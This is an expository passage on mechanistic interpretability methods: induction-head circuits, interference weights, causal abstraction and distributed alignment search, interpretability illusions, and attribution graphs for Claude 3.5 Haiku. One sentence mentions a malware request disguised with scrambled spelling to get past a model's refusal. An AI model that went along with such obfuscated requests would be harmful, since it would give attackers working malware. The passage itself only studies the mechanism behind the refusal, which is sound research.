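2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head gives a high attention score to any position where the previous token was "Aunt", which leads it to "Sally".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the output.

The second step corresponds to one term in the expansion of the attention score:

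$$t_i^{\top}\,\big(W_E^{\top}\, W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, W_E\big)\, t_{j-1}$$

This compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If the account is right, the matrix in brackets should match each token with itself and so have mostly positive eigenvalues, as a copying head's OV table does.

Elhage and colleagues found candidate heads by measuring the size of the product $W^{\text{ind}}_{QK} W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$ relative to the sizes of its two factors. They then checked the eigenvalues of the matching and copying matrices, and both sets were strongly positive for all the induction heads. The candidates could have failed this check, because a large product does not guarantee positive eigenvalues. The researchers also ran the model on repeated blocks of random tokens. The heads still attended to the correct positions, which the usual statistics of English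 could not explain.

A later correction fixed a bug that had affected the diagram of which heads work together and showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The three steps above describe the simplest possible induction head. How much of real heads' behaviour they explain has to be determined separately.

In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, restates these results in terms of features. In this version, a copying head turns a feature X into "say X", and a previous-token head turns X into "the previous token was X". An induction head matches X at the current position with "the previous token was X" at an earlier one. Olah also explains why the eigenvalue test worked. Token embeddings resemble very simple features in the earliest layers, and the unembedding vectors resemble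 "say X" features in the last ones, so tokens can stand in for features in a small model. Larger models have many features that do not correspond to a single token, and in 2021 there was no way to extract them.

### Why this stalls in full models

The weight matrices can't simply be multiplied together across an MLP layer. The product of those before it, $W_{\text{in}} W_{OV} W_E$, still shows which tokens drive each neuron when a head attends to them. For the last MLP layer, $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ shows which next tokens each neuron makes more likely. But the neurons in between need labels of their own, and Elhage and colleagues had little success finding them, except for some neurons very early in the model that responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

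The number of paths is also a problem. With $H$ heads in every layer, a path can go through any one of them or skip the layer, so $L$ layers have $(1+H)^L$ paths. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths even without the MLP layers and with all attention weights held fixed. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could measure the effect of paths through two heads in a row and found it small enough to ignore. They expected such paths to matter more in larger models.

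Replacing neurons with features that have clear meanings would help with the labels, but superposition affects the connections between features as well. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, suppose the network only needs to pass each feature on unchanged. The effective weights between the features are the dot products of their directions:

$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

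The −½ entries in this table exist only because three directions have to share two dimensions, though a reader could take them to mean that each feature suppresses the other two. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such entries interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained two copies of a small network from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

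Olah and colleagues also built a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not cleanly remove the interference. They suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to describing how a model works in general, as opposed to how it handled one prompt.

### Interference in a trained language model

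Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But in the table that maps tokens directly to logits, the largest entry for "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

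The full prediction combines three paths. The direct path, which also includes information about position, scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high.

To study this systematically, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a stand-in that computes nearly the same output from features that are rarely active. They then multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million weights, and scored them in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises without it. This is expensive to compute, so they also used a cheaper score that they call effectiveness:

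$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and each token counts toward the variance in proportion to its output probability $p$. A weight that raises the logits of only very unlikely tokens scores close to zero, even if the weight is large.

The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and it made the loss worse. Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place. But large weights are not always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on a Chinese full stop and on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful.

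Another feature responds to line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, so a description based on them would wrongly call it a position feature. A second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, almost cancels the variation in the position weights. The weight from the line-break token is unremarkable. Most of the feature's activation comes from attention to surrounding code, and strongly negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from responding to them.

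Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Even so, the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is about 50 million, far more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample, nearly half the weights helped on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering alone will not produce a readable model and that a better choice of units is more promising.

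### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

One way to handle the large number of paths is to study one prompt at a time and use features at every layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its method explains the attention weights, which the earlier circuit tracing work took as given.

They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active features. If feature $a$ has direction $w_a$ and strength $f_a(i)$ at position $i$, the attention score is approximately

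$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; w_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_b$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and extra terms for biases and errors make the sum exact. A second calculation measures how much each head contributes to the connection between two features. Because features are available at every layer, each connection crosses only one layer of attention, so the number of paths no longer becomes unmanageable.

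The team tried the method on "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They found the two stages of an induction circuit, but the matching used more than token identity. The heads that moved "Aunt" information to "Sally" responded to a first name preceded by a title. The induction heads favoured names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

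In another case, Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found some heads that attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others that do so when it doesn't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had first guessed that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again without any clear sign that the model had computed the sum first.

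The older eigenvalue test, which uses no features, gave a matching result. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for heads that detect a fit and mostly negative for heads that detect a mismatch.

The method has gaps. It explains attention scores but not the competition between positions that softmax creates, so researchers have to look for inhibitory effects by hand. Some inputs also end up in error terms, and Kamath and colleagues couldn't, for example, trace how the model recognises 1945 as the year the Second World War ended. Because the feature strengths come from running the model on a prompt, the result describes only that prompt, unlike the 2021 tables.

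### Singular directions

Other researchers have looked for smaller units in the weights themselves. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition,

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

in which each term responds to the input along one direction, scales it by $\sigma_k$ and produces output along another. All the input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are all the output directions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small and to the input and output matrices of its MLP layers. They then trained a mask that kept as few directions as possible while staying close to the original model's predictions. Outside the QK matrices, the directions they masked out received activations from a contrasting prompt instead of going silent.

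On the indirect object task, about 9% of the directions were enough for 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. For choosing between "he" and "she", 3% of the directions gave 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full model. For predicting a number greater than an earlier one, the masked model scored only 0.33 on exact match, which seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that pruning had minimal impact.

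Ahmad and colleagues also tried to label individual directions in head 9.6, one of the Name Mover Heads in the 2022 circuit. One direction had positive values for names and negative values for verbs such as "went" and "gave". A second responded strongly to names, often more so at their first mention. A third responded almost only to the first token of the text. If these labels are right, "Name Mover" describes only one of the things the head does.

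The labels rest mainly on which tokens produce high values, and Ahmad and colleagues say they have not established each direction's causal role. One singular direction may also mix several features, because singular directions must be at right angles to each other, while features in superposition overlap.

### Sparse weights and decomposed parameters

A more drastic solution is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. Turner and colleagues describe how Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. A neuron in such a network has only a few connections, so a researcher can list them and has far fewer paths to check. Gao and colleagues then pruned each model further to isolate the circuit for a particular task.

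Sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models improved the trade-off. The approach also explains only the new sparse model, not an ordinary model already in use. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the experiment and found compact, readable circuits that could misrepresent what the model computed.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split up the weights of a model that had already finished ordinary training. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

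$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Unlike singular directions, these pieces can overlap and can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns, so they can represent features in superposition. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token. Training rewards decompositions in which few pieces are necessary and the rest can be switched off, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. An adversarial procedure searches for the combinations that change the output most.

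They applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 pieces, of which about 205 were necessary at any one position. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Resistance to adversarial choices was limited, as the output stayed fairly close to the original after 20 steps of the search but not after 160. Giving the method more capacity did not make it use more pieces, whereas transcoders tend to split their features when given more capacity.

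The pieces of the query and key matrices also divide up the QK circuit:

$$W^h_{QK} = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}\,\big(u^h_{Q,c}\cdot u^h_{K,c'}\big)\, v_{K,c'}^{\top}$$

This resembles the sum over feature pairs, but the units come from the parameters and can extend across several heads. One pair of units accounted for attention to recent tokens in most heads of the second layer. The head normally called the previous-token head did this most strongly, but it placed only about 60% of its attention on the previous token and also did other things. For this model, "a head attends to the previous token" is therefore not quite accurate, because several heads share the pair of units that produces the behaviour.

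Even these smaller units don't come with plain-language descriptions, so Braun and colleagues labelled them by looking at the texts that activate them, partly with an automated method. That method missed that two of the query pieces mainly respond to tokens near the start of a sequence. Another query piece responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes first, as in "it is" or "there are", because only then is there a matching key. The label "linking verbs" would leave out this condition. The matching is also imprecise, so a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

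## Testing whether a proposed algorithm is in the network

Researchers can also start from a proposed algorithm. They write it as a causal model, naming each variable before they examine any activations, and then test whether any parts of the network behave like those variables.

A common test case is hierarchical equality. Given four items, the task is to decide whether (a = b) = (c = d), which is true when both pairs match or when neither does. Psychologists use a version with pictures to study abstract thought in children and animals, as Geiger and colleagues recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The obvious algorithm checks whether a equals b and whether c equals d, then compares the two answers. A neural network trained on the task might use this algorithm or reach the right outputs some other way.

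### A swap on hierarchical equality

The test uses interchange interventions, the same kind of swap that distinguished the two name algorithms earlier. It needs a base input, which the network processes, and a source input, which supplies the value to insert.

For example, the base input (1, 1, 2, 3) has an equal first pair and an unequal second pair, so the output is "false". The source input (4, 5, 6, 6) has an unequal first pair and an equal second pair, so its output is also "false". Moving the value of "a equals b" from the source to the base makes both pairs in the base count as unequal, so the causal model outputs "true". If some part of the network plays the role of "a equals b", moving that part's activations from the source run to the base run should also produce "true". Neither input gives "true" by itself, so the network can't pass the test by repeating the source's answer.

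A single swap is weak evidence, because other algorithms may predict the same result. Suppose the network instead stores the value of a and does everything else in one later step. The table compares the two algorithms' predictions for the same base and three different sources.

| Source | Output after swapping "a equals b" | Output after swapping the value of a |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6, 6) | true | true |
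| (1, 2, 6, 6) | true | false |
| (4, 4, 6, 6) | false | true |

Researchers therefore run thousands of swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA. This is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{s\to b} = A_{s\to b}\,\big]$$

$D$ is the set of base and source pairs, $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's output after the swap, and $A_{s\to b}$ is the causal model's output. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

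### Causal abstraction and the alignment map

Causal abstraction extends the comparison from single swaps to a relation between whole models. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the causal model. A function $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of $H$'s variables, and a function $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on $H$. The relation holds if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

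$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the causal model.

Variables that look sensible can fail this condition. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, describes the example that motivated some of the early theory. Experiments seemed to show that higher total cholesterol both raises and lowers the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL and LDL, which have different effects, so raising the total has no single result. A causal model that contains only the total therefore can't match what happens in the body.

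*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention also doesn't tell us where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, we need an alignment, which gives each variable its own group of activations and a rule for reading its value from them. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which an alignment is easy to find. One pair of neurons computes max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Both are zero when a equals b, and otherwise exactly one is positive. We can assign the variable "a equals b" to this pair, with the rule that it is true when the two neurons have the same value.

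In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely match separate groups of neurons. Atticus Geiger and others found no such groups in a network that had learned hierarchical equality, but they did find a match after rotating the activation space. The function that changes the coordinates is called the alignment map, written $\phi$. To swap a variable, we now convert both activation vectors with $\phi$, replace the base's coordinates for that variable with the source's, and convert back with $\phi^{-1}$, so $\phi$ has to be reversible.

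Earlier theory could not handle variables that share neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended it to cover them, and showed that activation patching, steering and several other methods are special cases of the same framework.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the rotation by training. It looks for a few directions in activation space that together hold one variable. These directions are the rows of a matrix $R$. Each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. A swap then replaces the base activation with

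$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

$R$ measures how far the source differs from the base along the chosen directions, and $R^{\top}$ turns that difference back into a change in the full space.

For example, take one direction in two dimensions, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let $h_{\text{base}} = (3, 1)$ and $h_{\text{source}} = (1, 5)$. Along $r$, the base has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 and the source has the value 4.6. The difference is 2, so the swap adds $2r = (1.2, 1.6)$ to the base and gives $h' = (4.2, 2.6)$. This vector has the source's value of 4.6 along $r$ and keeps the base's value of −1.8 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). Swapping a single neuron could only have produced (1, 1) or (3, 5).

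Training works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, the token positions and the number of directions.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the causal model to work out the correct output after each swap.
3. Run the network with the swap and check how much probability it gives to that output.
4. Adjust $R$ to raise this probability, leaving the network's own weights alone.
5. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

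The training labels are the causal model's predictions, and the score depends only on outputs. The procedure doesn't check whether the network uses these directions in the same way when nobody intervenes. The alignment also need not be unique, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes, so finding one set of directions doesn't rule out others.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiments on a hierarchical equality network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, IIA for the two equality variables was much lower in the third layer than in the first two. When the value of *a* was swapped, the network matched the causal model only about half the time in any layer, no better than guessing. On this evidence, the network compares the items within each pair early, and by the last layer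 no rotation can cleanly separate the two results.

### Language models and HyperDAS

A variable could be in any of a language model's many layers and token positions, and researchers must also choose how many directions to use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns this number during training. They applied it to Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, on the task of deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. According to Zhang, they found directions for true-or-false variables in the proposed algorithm, and the alignment held when the inputs and the surrounding text varied.

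*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of positions. The user names a concept in words, such as "the country of a city", and a second transformer, called a hypernetwork, selects where to intervene in the target model. For example, given the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the source prompt "I love Paris", the hypernetwork selects the positions to use for the intervention.

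1. The hypernetwork processes the description, attends to the target model's activations on both prompts, and condenses the result into a single vector.
2. It pairs tokens from the two prompts. Here it pairs "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It adapts a stored set of directions $R_0$ to the concept. It computes a vector $v$ and sets $R = R_0\,(I - 2vv^{\top}/v^{\top}v)$, a reflection that keeps the directions at right angles.
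4. It swaps the activations along these directions, and the target model completes the base prompt with "France".

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama3-8B with RAVEL, a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity, such as a scientist's birth year and field of study. RAVEL measures the share of swaps that change the target attribute and the share that leave a different attribute unchanged. It averages the two scores because copying the whole activation vector would probably do well on the first and badly on the second. HyperDAS set a new record on RAVEL with 128 directions out of 4,096. It did even better when the researchers trained a separate version for each type of entity, such as cities or Nobel laureates.

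A hypernetwork this flexible might insert information into the target model instead of finding what is there. Because it receives both the concept's name and the base prompt, it could also learn to intervene only when the prompt asks about that concept, which would raise its score without separating any concepts. Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt to block this shortcut. The hypernetwork can blend several tokens during training, but at test time they force it to pair each token with at most one other.

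HyperDAS comes close to accepting a semantic description as its input, but the description only names a concept and doesn't include any steps. If the concept is a city's country, for example, a good score shows that the model represents the country separately from the city's other attributes at some position. It doesn't show how the model arrived at the country.

### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

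IIA often falls between chance and 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* how to interpret a score of 70%, since the causal model could be mostly right or completely misleading.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10. At every layer they ran DAS for seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable, which was a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the sum of all three. Up to layer 4, the single numbers had high IIA, so the network had not started adding. By layer 11, they could find only the full sum. The transition between these layers was gradual, and no partial sum fitted every input. $X+Y$ did better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 attends only backwards and cannot use $Z$ while it processes $Y$.

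The full sum had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including the early ones where no addition had taken place. The only variable in this causal model equals the output, so the model specifies no intermediate steps, and DAS only has to find enough directions to carry everything that affects the answer. A perfect IIA therefore means little unless the variable differs from the output.

Pîslar and colleagues then allowed different causal models to cover different inputs. In their illustration, a combined model adds $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, adds $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is 4 to 6, and uses the full sum otherwise. They define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that do not fall back on the trivial full-sum model:

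$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

To assign the inputs, they test swaps between every pair of inputs and rank each input by how well its swaps succeed. They add inputs to a causal model in that order as long as the average IIA stays above a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the model generally covers fewer inputs.

They also tried Boolean expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)", with 64 possible inputs. One combined model covered 75% of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while its component causal models covered at most 50% each. Another combination covered 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every causal model covered all the inputs, so a single model with an IIA of 80% can look complete while failing on a sizeable group of inputs.

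The method is more informative than an average, but it chooses the groups based on which swaps worked, so the inputs in a group may have nothing else in common. Unlike a list of inputs, a rule such as "adds $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3" would predict what happens on a new input.

### Any algorithm can match any network

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible alignment map. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some limit on the map, any algorithm can match any network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

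- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof turns the alignment map into a lookup table. No two inputs share an activation vector at any layer, so the vector identifies the input. Because there are far more real numbers than texts, the map can give every activation vector that occurs in practice a different value on every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, from which one can compute any variable in the algorithm.

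Suppose the map gives the base (1, 1, 2, 3) the coordinates (0.1, 0.1) and the source (4, 5, 6, 6) the coordinates (0.2, 0.2), where the first coordinate stands for "a equals b" and the second is spare. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's produces (0.2, 0.1), a combination that no ordinary input has. The map must turn this combination back into an activation vector, but nothing restricts which one, so it can return a vector from which the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. It can do the same for every swap and for any other algorithm, so the information about the right answer comes from the map and not from the network.

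The theorem shows that such a map exists, but it may not be possible to find one by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task of identifying the indirect object. Their causal model has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In models with random weights, the maps reached an IIA of 100% at every size. Those models can't do the task, so the result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the model can. On the hierarchical equality task, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% in a randomly initialised network.

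### What a linear restriction rescues

A rotation has too few adjustable numbers to work as a lookup table. In a layer of 16 neurons, it has 120, and Sutter and colleagues trained their maps for such layers on 1.28 million swaps. The same 120 numbers have to work for every swap, so training can't set the result of each one separately.

The best evidence that limiting the map's flexibility helps comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen themselves. Sutter and colleagues used a task that two formulas solve: "($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$)", and "$q$ and ($p$ or $r$)", where each letter states that a pair of items is equal. They trained one network so that specific neurons held the two "and" results of the first formula. At the layer with those neurons, rotations gave this algorithm a perfect IIA and the other about 75%. In a network trained on the second formula, that algorithm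 scored perfectly and the other about 65%. More flexible maps gave both algorithms near-perfect scores in both networks.

The Pythia results support the same conclusion. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's IIA rose along with the model's accuracy, while the IIA of an eight-layer flexible map was close to 100% from the start. However, linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

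A linear restriction is justified only if networks store variables along linear directions. Geiger and colleagues describe an exception that Róbert Csordás and others found in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. If a symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie on the same line, so no choice of directions can separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

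Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss variables that the network uses, while an unrestricted map can find variables that it doesn't use. They suggest choosing the type of map case by case. They lean towards linear maps because of their own results, but say they cannot formally justify this preference.

### Illusions along a single direction

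Even a swap along one straight direction can mislead, because it may change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates. The first is −1 or +1 depending on some feature of the input, but no later part of the network depends on it. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every ordinary input.

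Swapping either coordinate alone does not change the output. If DAS chooses the diagonal direction $r = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with a base of (−1, 0) and a source of (1, 0), the swap adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate and changes the output, just as it would if the network used the feature. But in ordinary runs the feature has no effect through these coordinates.

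Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. They also argued that a swap may legitimately change activations along directions that don't affect later layers. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the original paper and the reply. The point about these directions seems right, since a change that affects nothing downstream can't alter the output. But it doesn't cover the dormant coordinate, which the swap pushes into a state that no ordinary input produces.

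Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related problem that needs no dormant coordinate. They start with a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. They then add a neuron that is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman and has no connections to later layers, so the model's behaviour does not change.

If this neuron is the first coordinate, and the second is −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one, then "The man next to the counter" is (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" is (1, −0.5). With the sentence about the man as the base, a swap along the same diagonal gives (0, 0.5), so the model continues with "are". The swap has used a direction that separates men from women to push the activations along a different direction that controls the verb, which makes it look as if the model gives women plural verbs.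 Both directions vary in ordinary use, but they represent unrelated concepts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

They then found parasite features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Using only linear maps therefore makes false matches harder to find but does not rule them out. They conclude that a feature must match the algorithm under intervention to be faithful, but that a match does not guarantee that the feature is faithful.

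In the example with the added neuron, a full set of swaps would show that the rule is false. If the base and the source both describe a woman, the swap changes nothing and the model writes "is", but the rule predicts "are". A test set with only pairs of different genders would not reveal the error.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that naive definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. Geiger and colleagues answer that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much about the network. The lookup table gives control over the network, because every swap in it has the predicted effect, but it gives no guidance about inputs that are not in the table.

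They illustrate this with a child who solves the hierarchical equality task for shapes and faces. If the child is comparing two relations, the child should also be able to solve the task for arrows that point up or down. If not, the child's internal state never stood for "same" in general. Likewise, a claim about a network should hold for items the researchers did not use to find the alignment.

One of the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. When they used different names for training and testing, the flexible maps no longer found an alignment in the randomly initialised Pythia model. In the fully trained model, a flexible map still reached 100%, and a linear map scored reasonably well. The earlier success with random weights apparently depended on reusing the training names in testing.

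Geiger and colleagues are less accurate when they write that reversible neural networks could not learn the maps that the theorem describes. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the networks learned most of the maps tested. The clear exception was the causal model that stores the value of a. There, a flexible map could memorise a training set of 1,000 swaps, reaching over 99%, but it could not memorise the full set of 1.28 million, where it reached no more than 55%.

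Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to find variables in language models. Knowing where the variables were helped them predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as the price question with amounts in Turkish lira. However, new inputs would not expose every parasite feature. The added neuron in the example above responds to any woman, so the false rule about verbs would carry over to subjects absent from the training set.

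## Labelling the parts of a traced circuit

Causal abstraction can only test an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Circuit tracing instead starts with an attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to one output and how they affected each other. Researchers then describe the graph in words.

In the best-known example, described earlier, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by replacing its Texas features with California ones. Features don't come with names, so before the experiment someone had to find the features and decide that "Texas" was the right word for them.

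### The replacement model

To avoid working with polysemantic neurons, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder. Like the transcoder described earlier, it stands in for MLP computation, but each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

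Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active that layer's features are, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises differences between the imitation and the real output, as well as having many active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 22%.

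Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues left out any on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, researchers build a more exact version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model. These adjustments guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer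 in the same way.

### From activations to a graph

Once attention and normalization are fixed, the input to each feature is simply a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient, meaning how much the target's input changes for each unit of change in the source.

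Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.7 towards a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them has a weight of 2.1. A "state" feature adds 0.6 and an error term adds 0.3. The total input to the "Texas" feature is then 3.0, of which 70% comes from "Dallas", 20% from "state" and 10% from the error term.

Besides features, the graph contains nodes for the input tokens, the most likely outputs and the error terms. An error node affects other nodes but has no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace the computation back past it. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why a model had refused a malware request that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find the source of the refusal.

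Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues make all the edge weights positive and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other node, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \ldots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

To continue the example, suppose the output "Austin" gets 50% of its input from a "say Austin" feature, 30% from "Texas" and 20% from "Dallas". Suppose also that "say Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas". The influence of "Dallas" on the output is the sum of three paths:

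| Path | Influence |
|---|---|
| Dallas → Austin | 0.20 |
| Dallas → Texas → Austin | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Dallas → Texas → say Austin → Austin | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21 |
| Total | 0.62 |

By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

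### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. To label a feature node, a researcher looks at the texts that activate the feature most strongly (its top examples), the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and many features in late layers promote a particular output, so they get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

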